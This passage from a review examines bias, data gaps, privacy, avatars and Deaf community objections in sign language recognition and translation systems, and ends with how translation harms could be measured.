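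Both systems did better on average on videos where software detected lighter skin, and the keypoint system fell further behind on the darkest tones. The software estimated skin tone from one frame per video and often misclassified colour videos as black and white, so poor lighting may be part of the cause.

The result still matters because many researchers assume that keypoints solve this problem. *JSL-DC* (2026), which presents a dataset of Japanese Sign Language with only Japanese signers, predicts that keypoint methods will be robust to differences in skin tone. But if the program that finds the keypoints works less well for some people, removing the picture afterwards doesn't help them.

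Unusually slow or fast signing had a clearer effect. The keypoint system recognised about 64 per cent of signs when the right hand moved slightly slower than average for that sign, but only 24 per cent when it moved much slower. Accuracy was 51 per cent for the fastest signing. Older participants made longer videos, partly because they paused before and after signing, but accuracy did not decline steadily with age. It was highest for people in their twenties and sixties.

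ASL Citizen does not include signers' race or ethnicity, so it cannot show directly how well systems understand Black signers. The British Deaf Association (2025) asks whether AI will understand regional signs in BSL, and whether developers will study the signing of Black and ethnic minority people as deeply as that of white people. Developers cannot answer these questions without recording signers' region, race and ethnicity.

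### What the attempted fixes achieved

Atwell and colleagues retrained the keypoint system in several ways, mostly by showing it some kinds of video more often.

| Training | All signers | Women | Men | Women's accuracy divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 52.4% | 44.1% | 62.4% | 0.71 |
| More videos of typical length | 54.9% | 46.7% | 64.8% | 0.72 |
| The same, women's videos only | 54.0% | 46.2% | 63.0% | 0.73 |
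| More high-quality video | 47.2% | 39.5% | 56.5% | 0.70 |
| More low-quality video | 55.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% | 0.74 |
| Originally released system | 59.4% | 52.0% | 68.4% | 0.76 |

Showing the system more low-quality video helped both women and men, but the gap between them shrank only from 18 points to 17. The retrained systems also started from a weaker baseline than the one released with ASL Citizen, which was more accurate for both groups than the best fix and more equal between them. Two other methods failed. Adjusting the training labels to remove the link with gender widened the gap, and training on women alone left women's accuracy at 21 per cent and men's at 29.

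Differences in filming conditions are easier to fix. *SignNet-1M* (2026) tests recognition on videos with altered viewpoints and lighting. On German weather forecasts, these changes raised the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra glosses, from 22 to 51 per cent. Training on similarly varied video brought it down to 28 per cent. But changing the camera angle doesn't add dialects to the training data, or examples of how people sign with arthritis.

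A standard way to clean training data is to give less weight to examples that look unusual, on the assumption that their labels are wrong. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) cautions that this may harm signers whose style is rare in the data. For example, a program can treat a correctly labeled regional sign as a mistake.

### How averages hide the gaps

About one signer in ten is left-handed. Suppose a system correctly translates 80 per cent of right-handed people's sentences and 40 per cent of left-handed people's, for an average of 76 per cent. An update then raises accuracy for right-handed signers to 85 per cent and lowers it for left-handed signers to 30. The average rises to 79.5 per cent, and the developer reports progress. A test set without left-handed signers would have shown 80 and then 85 per cent, with no sign that the system works poorly for left-handed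 signers.

Disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for each group, would reveal the loss. Google DeepMind says it worked on fairness for left-handed signers and on one-handed signing, which people use while holding a phone. But its August announcement gives no separate scores for either.

Few datasets include enough people in each group to report results by group. A test set of 11 signers might include one older Black woman or none. Researchers can still publish each signer's score, as Artiaga and colleagues did, which at least shows the worst result. In a Northeastern University (2026) article, Malihe Alikhani, a co-author of the bias study, says she wants the Deaf community to define success, "not just a number or an accuracy rate".

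### Languages with almost no data

YouTube-SL-25 contains 3,207 hours of captioned signing, of which 1,394 are in ASL. The amounts for other languages fall off quickly.

| Sign language | Hours | YouTube channels |
|---|---|---|
| American | 1,394 | 2,523 |
| Indian | 209 | 8 |
| German | 108 | 65 |
| British | 74 | 60 |
| Pakistani | 25 | 1 |
| Mexican | 4 | 3 |
| Vietnamese | 3 | 1 |

All the Pakistani signing in YouTube-SL-25 comes from one channel, so a system would learn the language as that channel presents it. The collection includes at least 55 sign languages, but Tanzer and Zhang named it after the 25 or so with at least 15 hours to avoid overstating its coverage. Even 15 hours is very little. Coverage is especially thin for Africa, Central and South America, Central Asia and Southeast Asia, although Brazilian Sign Language has 101 hours.

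The selection method partly explains the imbalance. One of the researchers, a hearing signer, went through the candidate channels in four days and kept videos with well-timed captions. Most of the Central and South American material showed live events with a small interpreter in the corner and poorly timed captions, so little of it qualified. Tanzer and Zhang expect polished videos to be more common in rich countries, and conclude that researchers must learn to use lower-quality material in future work.

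Religious videos fill some gaps. JWSign has 184 hours of Mexican Sign Language, but it covers a narrow range of subjects, such as Bible translations, so its vocabulary would be of limited use at a hospital or bank. *The TUB Sign Language Corpus Collection* (2025) instead gathers videos by hand, including some in several Latin American sign languages, and records each video's subject and licence. In *Kenyan Sign Language (KSL) Dataset*, Wanzare, Okutoyi and colleagues (2024) set out to record a representative sample of Kenya's deaf community. They relied largely on reading tasks, which may have led people to sign in a way closer to English than they do in conversation.

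Data from one sign language can help with another. Google DeepMind trained its phone system on more than 100,000 hours from over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of them in ASL, and found that it did better than systems trained on one language. Tanzer and Zhang also found gains for both well-resourced and poorly resourced languages. But some data from the target language is still necessary. In *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Recognition of Sign Language Handshapes* (2026), systems trained only on ASL did much worse on another sign language. The best system on that language scored 27 per cent on handshapes and had been the weakest on ASL.

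### More recordings and the signer's privacy

More data improves accuracy, but the gains shrink. The ASL Citizen researchers' system got 16 per cent of signs right when trained on a quarter of their videos, 48 per cent with half, 59 with three quarters and 63 with the full set. The last 10,000 videos added only four points, while the gap between the signers it recognised best and worst was 32. Recording new kinds of signers is likely to help those it recognises worst more than recording more signers like the ones already included.

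The people most often missing from datasets may also have the most to lose from taking part. In a small community, others can easily recognise a Deaf person by face or signing style. Once a dataset is public, nobody can recall every copy. A signer who agreed to help build a dictionary may later find the video used in a system that generates synthetic people.

Hiding signers' faces is an imperfect solution because it can remove meaning, since raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a question. Even in fingerspelling, where the hands form the letters, removing the face from FSboard's keypoints raised the share of wrong characters from 11.1 to 12.0 per cent, probably because some signers mouth the words. Hiding the face could reduce accuracy much more in full sentences once systems learn to use facial grammar properly.

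Keypoints hide a signer's appearance but keep the way they move. *SignDATA* (2026), a set of tools for preparing signing videos, therefore treats them as a research format, not a guarantee of privacy. Lakhal and Bowden built a system that instead replaces the signer with an artificial person who makes the same movements. If it changed a handshape or an expression, the mistake would end up in the published data.

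The case is stronger for smaller, paid collections in which signers choose what to share and consent separately to publication and to the generation of new signing. ASL Citizen shows that this can work for single signs. Collecting video this way is slower and more expensive than scraping, and for a language with four hours of video it may take years to produce a useful translator. Scraping would not solve that problem either, because so little video exists.

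### How avatars depict Deaf people

Unlike a written translation, a signed one usually has a face, and someone has to choose it. Lakhal and Bowden ask whose appearance signed content should show. Their system can apply one signer's movements to generated pictures of people of any ethnicity, so the same sentence can appear with many different signers.

Changing an avatar's appearance does not change its signing. If the signer in the source video is a white interpreter, every avatar made from it signs like a white interpreter. An avatar that looks like a Black Deaf woman would not use the larger signing space or the vocabulary of Black ASL unless the original signer did. Some viewers might find this mismatch worse than an avatar of no particular race.

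The training data also matters for how avatars look. Lakhal and Bowden trained the system on YouTube-SL-25, where classifiers detected darker skin (the darker half of a ten-point scale) in only 1.9 per cent of the hours. The system might therefore draw hands and faces less accurately for darker-skinned avatars. Participants in the user study rated accuracy and realism, so the study doesn't show whether Deaf viewers felt that the avatars represented them.

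Avatars can also spread one version of a language. NVIDIA's platform teaches ASL with a single 3D avatar demonstrating an approved set of signs. The app planned for JSL-DC would teach hearing parents one variant of each Japanese sign, which is sensible for beginners. But a child's school or family may use a different variant, and learners who have only seen the app's version may think it is wrong. An app could reduce this risk by showing regional variants signed by people from those regions.

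According to the European Union of the Deaf's *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI affects both how sign languages appear to the public and how people perceive Deaf identities. Respondents to the international survey by Atwell and colleagues, which had a sample of 42, also raised cultural erasure as a concern. Both sources report what people fear. Researchers could test part of the concern by showing Deaf viewers the same message from avatars that differ only in appearance, then from avatars that differ only in signing style, and asking which ones they understand, trust and recognise as their own.

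## Deaf objections to the aims of the research, and replies

More representative data and more varied avatars would not answer every objection, because many Deaf researchers and organisations also dispute what the technology is for and who makes the decisions. Desai and colleagues checked several of these objections against recent papers, deliberately using five reviewers who are all deaf or hard of hearing. They explain that Deaf authors have to choose their words carefully when they suggest to hearing collaborators that those collaborators may be adding to the bias.

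The team searched a preprint server for computer science papers from January 2021 to November 2023 that contained the term "sign language", and found 222. They kept papers on systems that take signing as input, which excluded sign generation. Two reviewers read each abstract and a third settled disagreements, which left 137 papers. The team then dropped 26 papers from 2021 and 2022 that had not passed peer review, and ten more that did not fit. Of the remaining 101 papers, 51 date from 2023. The team accepted preprints from that year because many might still be under review.

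| Finding | Main counts |
|---|---|
| Most papers set out to remove a communication barrier | 64 of 101 papers |
| The data often doesn't match the intended users | 41 of 60 papers on continuous signing used datasets that contain only interpreters |
| The labels have little basis in linguistics | 51 of 101 papers used glosses, and 11 didn't specify their labels |
| New models inherit the flaws of older ones | 34 of 101 papers relied on keypoints from software not trained on signing |

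The counts stop in 2023 and don't cover avatars. They also can't show why researchers made these choices, and much of the argument is about those reasons.

### Deafness as a communication problem

Many of the papers justify their work on the grounds that deaf people sign and hearing people don't, so the two groups have no common language. On this view, that cuts deaf people off from society, and a translation system would reconnect them.

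Desai and colleagues dispute each step. Many deaf people don't sign, often because doctors advised their parents against it. Many signers read and write the majority language, so they lack access to sound, not a shared language. Most also have ways of dealing with hearing people, and a new tool will at first add only a little to these. A paper that describes deaf people as lonely and in need of rescue can therefore exaggerate its own importance. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their own education and literacy are not typical. For Deaf people who find written English difficult, the lack of a shared language is part of the problem.

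The focus on barriers also affects which systems researchers build. If the aim is access to speech, the obvious product is a translator. Only a few of the 101 papers studied a sign language for its own sake. One of these labelled the handshapes and other components of signs, and another predicted how closely signs resemble what they mean.

Deaf people's priorities give this objection some support. In the international survey by Atwell and colleagues, more than 80 per cent of the 21 Deaf respondents wanted more technology that works in sign language, while 57 per cent chose translation as a benefit. Atwell and colleagues stress that a higher share of hearing respondents, 67 per cent, chose translation, but that is six people out of nine and shows very little.

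The best reply is that the barriers exist and Deaf people report them. *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation* (Tran, Ladner and Bragg, 2023), a survey from Microsoft and the University of Washington, asked 32 deaf and hard-of-hearing ASL signers how often they had wanted an interpreter and been unable to get one. They reported this most often in medical settings, followed by work and education, although interpreting is mandatory in all three. Desai and colleagues do not deny this, and they praise a paper whose design suited the specific barrier it addressed in science education. Their objection is a strong criticism of the field's priorities, but it isn't a reason to reject a system that solves a problem Deaf people have described.

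### Hearing leadership

Building a dataset or a model involves trade-offs, such as choosing between a thousand hours of interpreted television and fifty hours of Deaf people talking to each other. Someone who doesn't sign may not realise there is a choice. Desai and colleagues argue that the people who will live with the results should decide. In their experience, Deaf researchers are often invited only after others have chosen the idea and the team, and sometimes only when the paper is nearly finished. A deaf researcher who answered the international survey described being slowly pushed out of the field. The British Deaf Association makes a similar complaint about UK policy, saying that deaf signers are supposed to benefit from AI but have had "little effective engagement".

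Desai and colleagues state in their review that hearing people who don't sign lead most of the research, but they don't count how many of the authors are hearing. Other causes could produce the same pattern. For example, a researcher comparing a new system with older ones has to use the same test data, whoever recorded it. Deaf involvement doesn't prevent every problem either, since two of the reviewers had worked on ASL Citizen, one of the datasets they criticise.

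Hearing researchers can reply that there are too few Deaf researchers to lead every project. Desai and colleagues agree, so they don't ask for a Deaf co-author on every paper, which would overload Deaf researchers and take time from their own work. They want hearing researchers to give up some control over the agenda and the public role, and to take on supporting work such as training and accessibility. They also worry that Deaf leadership could become tokenistic or favour Deaf people who already have the most influence. They leave open which Deaf researchers should lead.

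The European Union of the Deaf, which represents national deaf associations, goes further in its 2025 report. It wants deaf engineers, linguists and other professionals to lead the development, piloting and rollout of these systems.

### Labels and benchmarks

WLASL, the dataset of single signs from websites, shows why linguists object to the labels. It gives the sign for a present (a gift) and the sign for the present (now) the same label, PRESENT, because the English words are spelled the same. It also has separate labels for DORM and DORMITORY, although Desai and colleagues found that both refer to the same sign. A system that answers DORM when the label is DORMITORY is marked wrong even though it recognised the sign correctly.

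Such errors can make an improvement impossible to interpret. One paper in the review taught its model which English labels have similar meanings, on the theory that signs with related meanings often look alike, and reported better recognition. But the paper relied mainly on datasets like WLASL, so the model may only have learned that DORM and DORMITORY mean the same thing.

The models have a similar problem. Of the 59 that worked from video or images, 42 were first trained on other data. For 24 of those, that data contained no signing and was typically photographs or clips of people doing everyday things. In earlier work that Desai and colleagues cite, a model trained only on such clips recognised signs no better than chance. The reviewed papers all reported only overall scores, so none shows whether this early training helped with some signs and hurt with others.

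The usual defence is that crude labels are still useful. The question test by Ranum and colleagues supports this, since the one system trained with glosses beat all the gloss-free ones. Dropping glosses also doesn't remove the problem. Eighteen of the reviewed papers describe models trained directly on spoken-language text, often subtitles, which may leave out part of what the signer conveyed. Desai and colleagues would still allow glosses, but they want researchers to explain what their labels represent and to stop presenting a correct label as a translation.

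### Whether later work has changed

Some later work has responded to the call. In *SignGPT and the Visual Language Toolkit*, Brown, Ranum and colleagues (2026) describe tools from the UK's SignGPT project that use methods based on linguistics to recognise continuous signing. They also question whether interpreted television and scraped social media are realistic samples of signing. The yes/no question test by Karabüklü and colleagues uses videos that linguists annotated in detail. BackTranslation2.0 scores grammar and the form of signs separately.

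But in 2026 researchers still test systems on interpreted weather forecasts, build generators such as SeRV that leave out the face, and record datasets such as SIGMA-ASL with only novice signers. These examples don't show whether the proportions in the review have changed. A recent survey of 35 machine learning experts, cited in *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies* (Tang and Piper, 2026), also found misconceptions, even among those who had worked on sign languages.

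Researchers seem to find it easier to disclose their background than to change who leads the research. Desai and colleagues recommend that authors state their hearing status and their relationship to signing communities. Atwell and colleagues do this, as do Tang and Piper, who also asked a Chinese deaf professional to comment on their plans. But both studies have only hearing authors.

### "Good enough" and the standard of access

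Another objection applies even to a system that works fairly well. Public bodies and companies often have a legal duty to provide access, and they want to meet it cheaply. If a system produces signing that people can more or less follow, an institution may decide that it has met that duty. Once enough institutions do this, automatic signing becomes the norm, and a Deaf person who asks for an interpreter is asking for something extra. In Microsoft's survey, 28 of the 32 respondents feared that automatic translation would weaken their legal right to other kinds of support. De Meulder (2025), in *Deaf in AI*, treats the danger as an erosion of linguistic rights, and also criticises the tendency to treat interpreting as the main form of access.

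Asking users whether they are satisfied may not reveal the decline. According to Tang and Piper, De Meulder has warned that deaf people may expect less after a lifetime of putting up with uneven interpreting. Comparing a system to an interpreter has the same weakness if the interpreter is poor. A stricter test would compare what deaf people get with what hearing people get. If hearing travellers can repeat the new platform number after one announcement and deaf travellers can't, the service is unequal, even if the deaf travellers rate the avatar highly.

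Supporters reply that the alternative to the technology is often no interpreting at all. One respondent to the international survey had been unable to get services because interpreters were expensive and often unavailable, including when the respondent's children were young. Another valued the independence that technology gives people when no interpreter can come.

This reply assumes that the system won't change which other services are offered, but experience with video remote interpreting, in which a human interpreter appears on a screen, suggests that it might. One respondent welcomed video interpreting because it saves waiting for an interpreter to come to the doctor's office. Another had a friend with cancer who had to follow the screen while in extreme pain. Patients gain from being able to choose between the screen and an interpreter in the room, but a hospital that keeps only the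 screen makes things worse for some of them.

### Where Deaf organisations draw the line

The World Federation of the Deaf and WASLI's *WFD and WASLI Statement on Use of Signing Avatars* (2018) is cautious but doesn't reject avatars. WASLI is the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters. The two organisations see "real potential" in avatars but warn against using them to replace human signers. They are most worried about live, complex or important information, such as news, emergency announcements and politics. They give four reasons why avatars could not provide accurate live interpreting:

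- Many words have no single matching sign, so a translation also depends on grammar, meaning and how people use the language.
- Interpreters prepare and think about their audience, which an automated translation can't do.
- Sign dictionaries are too incomplete to supply all the signs and variants that an avatar needs.
- Avatars only turn speech into signing, and not the other way round.

Technology has weakened two of these objections. Current generators can produce movement without looking up each sign, though they still need examples of regional variants, and phones can now translate some signing into text. The objections about meaning and audience still apply, especially to systems that translate each sentence separately.

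The World Federation of the Deaf and WASLI accept avatars for fixed, pre-recorded customer information, such as where to check in at a hotel or where to queue at a station. Deaf people must have advised on the signed sentences, and there must be no live signing or interaction. Advice on the wording may not be enough, because it would not have revealed that the Berlin train avatar's sign for "Hanover" could also mean "blue". The advisers also need to see the finished signing.

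The two organisations also oppose formally standardising any sign language and advise against choosing only one sign for each word when documenting a language. Their position is hard to reconcile with keypoint distances, which penalise valid variants of a sign.

The World Federation of the Deaf's later documents are consistent with this statement. The *WFD Statement on the Adoption and Adaptation of Technologies and Accessibility* (2018) describes the effect of communication technology on deaf people's lives as mostly positive. The *WFD Position Paper on Accessibility* (2019) covers interpreting and new technology together. In a submission to the UN Human Rights Council, the federation supports digital teaching materials in sign languages but repeats its warning about replacing interpreters. It still lists the avatar statement among its policy documents.

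The European Union of the Deaf has responded to newer systems in more detail. Its report, by Filipe Venade, contains a 14-point ethical framework for developers and a declaration of 11 principles. One heading sums up its position as "AI as a Tool for Inclusion, Not Substitution". Among its demands are the following:

- Deaf people can choose between good human and digital options, and keep the right to a human interpreter, above all in health care, education, justice and politics.
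- Signers receive fair pay and can withdraw their consent. Cloning a signer's face or signing style needs separate written permission.
- Developers train systems on recordings of deaf native signers and never on interpreters.
- Users can complain and obtain a remedy in their national sign language when a system causes harm.

The data rule is the hardest to defend as written. It would end the use of interpreted broadcasts, a change Desai and colleagues would probably welcome. Read literally, it would also exclude deaf interpreters. If "native" means someone who has signed from early childhood, the rule also excludes the many deaf people who learned to sign later. Desai and colleagues criticise Sem-Lex for a similar restriction, arguing that excluding late learners from the data also excludes them as users.

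The rule also conflicts with the declaration's own principle that AI systems should include all life experiences and varieties of signing. A narrower rule that covered only the signing an avatar copies would largely avoid the conflict.

### What Deaf people want from the technology

The two surveys show that many Deaf people want some of this technology, usually with conditions.

| | Tran and colleagues | Atwell and colleagues |
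|---|---|---|
| Published | 2023 | 2025 |
| Respondents | 32 deaf and hard-of-hearing ASL signers in the US | 21 Deaf, 12 hard-of-hearing and 9 hearing people on five continents |
| Questions in | English and ASL video | Ten written languages |
| Expect services to be more available | 91% | Over 80% of Deaf and of hard-of-hearing respondents |
| Fear hearing people will profit | 91% | 81% of Deaf respondents |
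| Fear too few Deaf leaders or contributors | 81% | 71% of Deaf respondents |
| See no benefit | 0% | 14% of Deaf respondents |

When Atwell and colleagues asked whether anyone should develop sign language technology, 13 of the 21 Deaf respondents said yes and one said no. The other seven chose "other", often to set conditions. One was undecided but would agree "if Deaf researchers are involved at each step". Another feared that hearing people would make less effort to accommodate signers because they would assume "there's an app for that".

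The researchers behind the international survey contacted people and organisations in 35 countries, but Deaf people who have lived in North America account for about half of the Deaf respondents, Asia for the equivalent of one person, and South America for none. Microsoft's survey tested respondents' ASL and offered every question in ASL, but it took 45 minutes and recruited through email lists and social media, so people interested in technology may have been more likely to finish it.

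Microsoft's respondents were most willing to use automatic translation when going into a business, then at self-service kiosks and for informal learning. They were least willing to use it in mental health care, formal education and formal personal events. The Deaf organisations distinguish between settings in roughly the same way.

Respondents were split on medical care, with most choosing either the lowest or the highest level of willingness to use a system. Some Deaf people would thus use AI in a setting where the European Union of the Deaf wants to protect human interpreting. The two positions are compatible if patients have a real choice, because the organisation objects to institutions imposing AI, not to patients preferring it. Respondents rated the importance of accuracy at 4.9 out of 5 for medical use, compared with 3.6 for kiosks. No general translator existed in 2023, so they were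 judging an imagined system, and their willingness doesn't carry over to a product that misses questions or negation.

Both surveys contain at least one conclusion that their numbers don't support. Tran and colleagues report that people who already knew about automatic sign language translation had fewer concerns, and suggest that education could reduce concern. But in their data, the people who knew about it chose an average of 32.7 concerns from a list of 41, and the others chose 26.6, so either the text or the numbers are reversed.

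Atwell and colleagues suggest that people who regard deafness as a cultural identity are more sceptical of sign language AI than those who regard it as a disability. Only two people chose disability alone, and both supported development. Of the 13 who chose only cultural identity, 77 per cent were in favour, compared with 62 per cent of the 26 who chose both. In this sample, regarding deafness as a cultural identity did not predict opposition.

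### What a translation should achieve

The organisations and surveys leave open what a good translation would be. To explore this, Tang and Piper interviewed 13 deaf people in China who publish signed videos, including news, mathematics lessons and legal advice. Many have both deaf and hearing viewers, and some viewers read Chinese well while others rely on signing. The creators rarely translate sentence by sentence.

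In one video, a signer explains the term "turning point", which was common in pandemic news. The signer first signs "turning" and "point", then traces a curve with one hand, points to its lowest part with the other, and signs "change" there. Tang and Piper consider this visual version more intuitive for deaf viewers. The literal version would probably get a higher back-translation score, because a model can easily turn those signs back into "turning point". The model might translate the curve as a sentence about a line that falls and then changes, which shares few words with the original.

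The creators disagree about how far a translation can move from the original. One, who also works as a professional interpreter, rejected explaining depression through a story about someone who can't sleep, because insomnia is a different condition. Another teaches China's Civil Code through stories about real people, because most of his viewers find the formal version hard to follow. He accepts that this is informal, and that an official translator or teacher might have to use the standard terms.

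Both can be right, because their translations have different purposes. Researchers should therefore first state who the translation is for and what those people need to do with it. For the legal videos, they could describe a dispute with a landlord and ask viewers what the law allows the tenant to do. A version for law students would also need to preserve the legal terms. For the depression video, they could ask viewers whether someone who sleeps badly for a week has depression. If a lively story leads most of them to say yes, the translation has failed, even if they found the signing clear and natural.

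One average score for all viewers would not be enough. A creator of mental health videos learned from viewers that the signing was too fast for some and the vocabulary too professional for others. The creator now signs simply and puts more detail in the captions, so that a mother who finds the captions difficult can hide them and still follow. A test of only the signing or only the captions would miss what some viewers understand from the video. Researchers would need to test the whole video with viewers who read the captions and viewers who hide them, and report the two groups' results separately.

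Tang and Piper conclude that translation is a flexible activity without definitive outputs, and suggest that systems could offer several versions for people to choose from and refine. That would suit a creator who has time to compare versions while preparing a video, but it suits a shop less well, because a customer there needs the correct price at once. Tang and Piper didn't test viewers, so their study can't show that the creators' methods work better. Most participants had a higher education, and only two of the 13 interviews took place in sign language. The creators' choices would be worth testing for comprehension with the deaf viewers they are meant to help.

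## Errors, harms and how harm is measured

A deaf viewer might come away from a signed video wrongly believing that a week of bad sleep means depression. The harm depends on what the viewer does next. Asking a doctor about it would take an hour, but starting to take a relative's pills could cause serious harm.

An error is output that differs in meaning from the original. A harm is a loss to someone, such as the loss of money, health, a legal right, dignity or control over a recording. Many errors harm nobody, because someone notices them or nothing depends on them. Some harms involve no error, as when a company translates a medical appointment correctly and then sells the video.

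Deciding whether someone has lost anything requires comparing their situation with either what they would have had without the system or what they are entitled to. A signing avatar at a station may leave deaf passengers better off than before but still worse off than hearing passengers.

### Five kinds of harm

| Harm | What people lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worse service for some users | Access that other users of the same system get | A travel app misreads one region's sign for a city |
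| Decisions made on a wrong translation | The result that a correct translation would have led to | A café serves nuts because the system left out a customer's allergy |
| Demeaning or fake signing | Dignity, or control over what they appear to have signed | A council publishes garbled signing as its BSL version |
| Loss of privacy | Control over who sees and uses recordings of them | A clinic's supplier trains an avatar on patients' videos |
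| Interpreter substitution | A human interpreter they needed | A hospital stops booking interpreters and offers an avatar |

The travel app is a realistic case, because the sign for PORTLAND in Maine means PURPLE elsewhere (Shaul, 2024, *Presentation to the Language Access Advisory Board*). But gaps in accuracy between groups of signers don't always harm the group with lower accuracy. If a hotel kiosk works for nine signers in ten and the reception desk stays open, the tenth guest checks in there as before and loses little. If the hotel closes the desk, that guest can't check in, even though the kiosk is just as accurate.

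Tim Riker, who teaches ASL at Brown University, asked a 2024 panel whether a system that works for 85 to 90 per cent of people is a success. His example, in 3Play Media's *Advocating for #DeafSafeAI Regulations* (2024), was software that books medical appointments back to back. It makes the clinic more efficient but disadvantages deafblind patients, who need more time.

A wrong translation can harm a patient even when the treatment goes well. For example, a hospital might use a signing avatar to translate a consent form that allows the surgeon to remove a lump and, if it proves to be cancer, the whole breast. The avatar signs fluently but leaves out the possible removal of the breast. The patient agrees, the lump is harmless, and the surgeon removes only the lump. A count of medical injuries would record nothing, but the patient never had the chance to refuse the larger operation. Nobody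 in the room is likely to notice the error, because the patient sees no obvious gap in the signing, the staff can't judge it, and the patient's signature makes the record look valid.

This failure would have been fairly easy to prevent. *BSL Is Not for Sale* (Hickman, Hagerty and Powell, 2025) distinguishes translation, which someone can check and correct before release, from live interpreting, where mistakes are hard to put right. A consent form can be translated in advance, so a Deaf translator could have compared the video with the text before any patient saw it.

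Both works warn against trusting labels such as "low risk". Hickman and colleagues note that misunderstanding a simple question at a pharmacy can have serious consequences, and the café example is based on Shaul's own peanut allergy.

The hard case for demeaning signing is an avatar that signs too badly to mislead any Deaf viewer into acting on a wrong message. A council using it can still claim publicly to have provided BSL, and hearing people who know no signers may mistake the output for the real language. A beginner who signs equally badly at a bus stop doesn't cause this harm, because nobody presents the beginner's signing as an official translation.

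A fake video could cause harm even if its signing is fluent, for instance by showing a Deaf leader endorsing a product. There seem to be no documented AI-made cases from 2025 or 2026, so this harm remains a prediction. According to Tang and Piper, poor representations of signing have already made deaf people sceptical of new sign language technology, including systems that can process visual signing.

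Harm to privacy is hard to judge when people agreed to one use of their recordings and researchers later find another. The BSL Corpus Project, funded from 2008 to 2011, filmed deaf signers across the UK to create a reference collection for research on the structure and use of the language. AI projects have since drawn on it. Hickman and colleagues ask how consent should work for uses that nobody foresaw. Some of those signers might welcome software that recognises BSL but object to a generator that copies their signing. They have lost some control even if nobody identifies them, but how serious that is depends on what they agreed to and whether they can still refuse.

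### Interpreter substitution

If a railway company puts a signing avatar on a platform where it has never offered an interpreter, the avatar replaces nobody, so this is not interpreter substitution. Deaf passengers are better off than with no signing at all if the avatar is clear and correct. They can still be harmed if they used to rely on the departure board and now follow the avatar to the wrong platform. The avatar could also lead to substitution later, if the company stops booking interpreters for complaints meetings because it "already provides BSL".

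The case is less clear-cut when a clinic can't get an interpreter for three weeks. Using an avatar today would replace the interpreter but spare the patient the wait. Many patients might accept that for a repeat prescription, but many would not for a cancer diagnosis. As with video interpreting, much depends on whether they can still have the interpreter later.

A patient who loses an interpreter also loses a safety check. *Towards equitable artificial intelligence for deaf and hard of hearing* (Loughrey, Brosens and colleagues, 2026) quotes a deaf contributor to a British Deaf Association paper, who describes interpreters clarifying points, adjusting their speed and using regional dialect. An interpreter can stop and ask when a patient looks puzzled. A system that only translates sentences may therefore leave more misunderstandings uncorrected, even if it has the same error rate as an interpreter.

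### Why error rates do not measure harm

The number of errors that nobody notices depends on three quantities:

unnoticed errors = N × e × (1 − c)

N is the number of messages, e is the share with an error that changes the meaning, and c is the share of those errors that the user catches.

In this invented example, two Deaf people use the same sign-to-text system. Each sends 1,000 messages, 3 per cent of which contain an error that changes the meaning. Both can read the English before sending it. One reads English very well and catches 90 per cent of the errors, while the other catches half.

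| | Errors | Caught | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reader of English | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Weaker reader of English | 30 | 15 | 15 |

The system's error rate is the same for both users, but the weaker reader sends five times as many wrong messages. Reporting error rates separately for the two groups wouldn't reveal this difference. In a satisfaction survey, the weaker reader might even rate the system higher, because they correct only 15 messages and may think it works well, while the strong reader has to correct 27 and may find it irritating.

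Users can miss more errors from a more accurate system if those errors are harder to spot. Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 5 to 2 per cent of messages, but the remaining errors read as sensible English. If users caught 90 per cent of the old errors and catch only 40 per cent of the new ones, they now miss 12 errors in every 1,000 messages instead of 5. In Google DeepMind's sentence about the bird of prey, a user could spot "eats grey" more easily than the missing claws.

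Users can catch errors only if they see the output. If the English appears only on a shop assistant's screen, most of the 30 errors may get through. With text-to-sign systems, the Deaf viewer sees the signing but not the original text, while the hearing person has the text but usually can't judge the signing.

An unnoticed error does not always cause harm, and three wrong messages about a drug dose may matter more than 15 about opening hours. Researchers could roughly estimate harm by multiplying the probability that someone acts on each unnoticed error by the size of the resulting loss, then adding up the results. They can measure how many errors go unnoticed by planting known errors in a system's output and recording which ones users catch. Measuring how often people act on errors and what they lose requires follow-up after real use, such as asking whether the person went to the right appointment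 or took the right dose.

People may also behave differently around the technology. Loughrey and colleagues cite research on speech recognition in conversations with deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Hearing speakers who knew the software was running stopped adapting their speech to help the listener and talked more naturally, which made their speech harder to transcribe. Nobody in that research was signing, but the same could happen in front of a signing avatar. A developer who tests a system on carefully spoken sentences would not detect this.

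### The #DeafSafeAI study

Interpreters of signed and spoken languages founded the Interpreting SAFE AI Task Force in 2023 to work on standards for automated interpreting. The task force brought in Deaf people and others close to the community, who formed the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting, led by two US organisations for interpreters and interpreter trainers. The group's report, *Deaf-Safe AI* (2024), is better known by its hashtag, #DeafSafeAI.

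The study's material came mainly from three webinars in autumn 2023, titled "Are Deaf Communities READY for AI?", according to Kent's announcement of the report, *What do you know about AIxAI?* (2024). The Advisory Group then sorted what people had said into recurring themes, a method called thematic analysis. The study was not a survey in the usual sense, although the group calls it a survey of people who use ASL interpreting in the press release *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI* (2024). Star Grieser, who heads the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf, told the 2024 panel that the group had also wanted to develop its own surveys in ASL but ran out of time.

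Killian, Grieser and colleagues (2024), in *Advocating for #DeafSafeAI Regulations*, the slides from the same panel, set out three impact areas:

| Impact area | Main concerns |
|---|---|
| Results and outcomes | Individuals' freedom to use or refuse a system, and control by Deaf organisations over its adoption |
| Technological quality | Training data, the design of models, safety and security, and informed consent |
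| Readiness | Whether sign recognition works well enough, whether Deaf communities are prepared, and who answers for mistakes |

"Results" here are short-term measures, such as a single test of translation accuracy, and "outcomes" are longer-term effects on people. This is close to the distinction between errors and harms. The participants gave social questions nearly as much weight as technical ones, so a better translation model would address only some of their concerns.

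Shaul, who presented the method to the panel, listed two weaknesses. Three webinars don't represent all signers, and a thematic analysis can miss points everybody agrees on, because people spend little time discussing them. If all the participants had thought it obvious that hospitals shouldn't use AI in an emergency, the subject might hardly appear in the results. Like the respondents to Microsoft's 2023 survey, the participants were imagining a general translator that did not exist yet. Researchers can use the study to decide which harms to look for, but not to estimate how often they happen.

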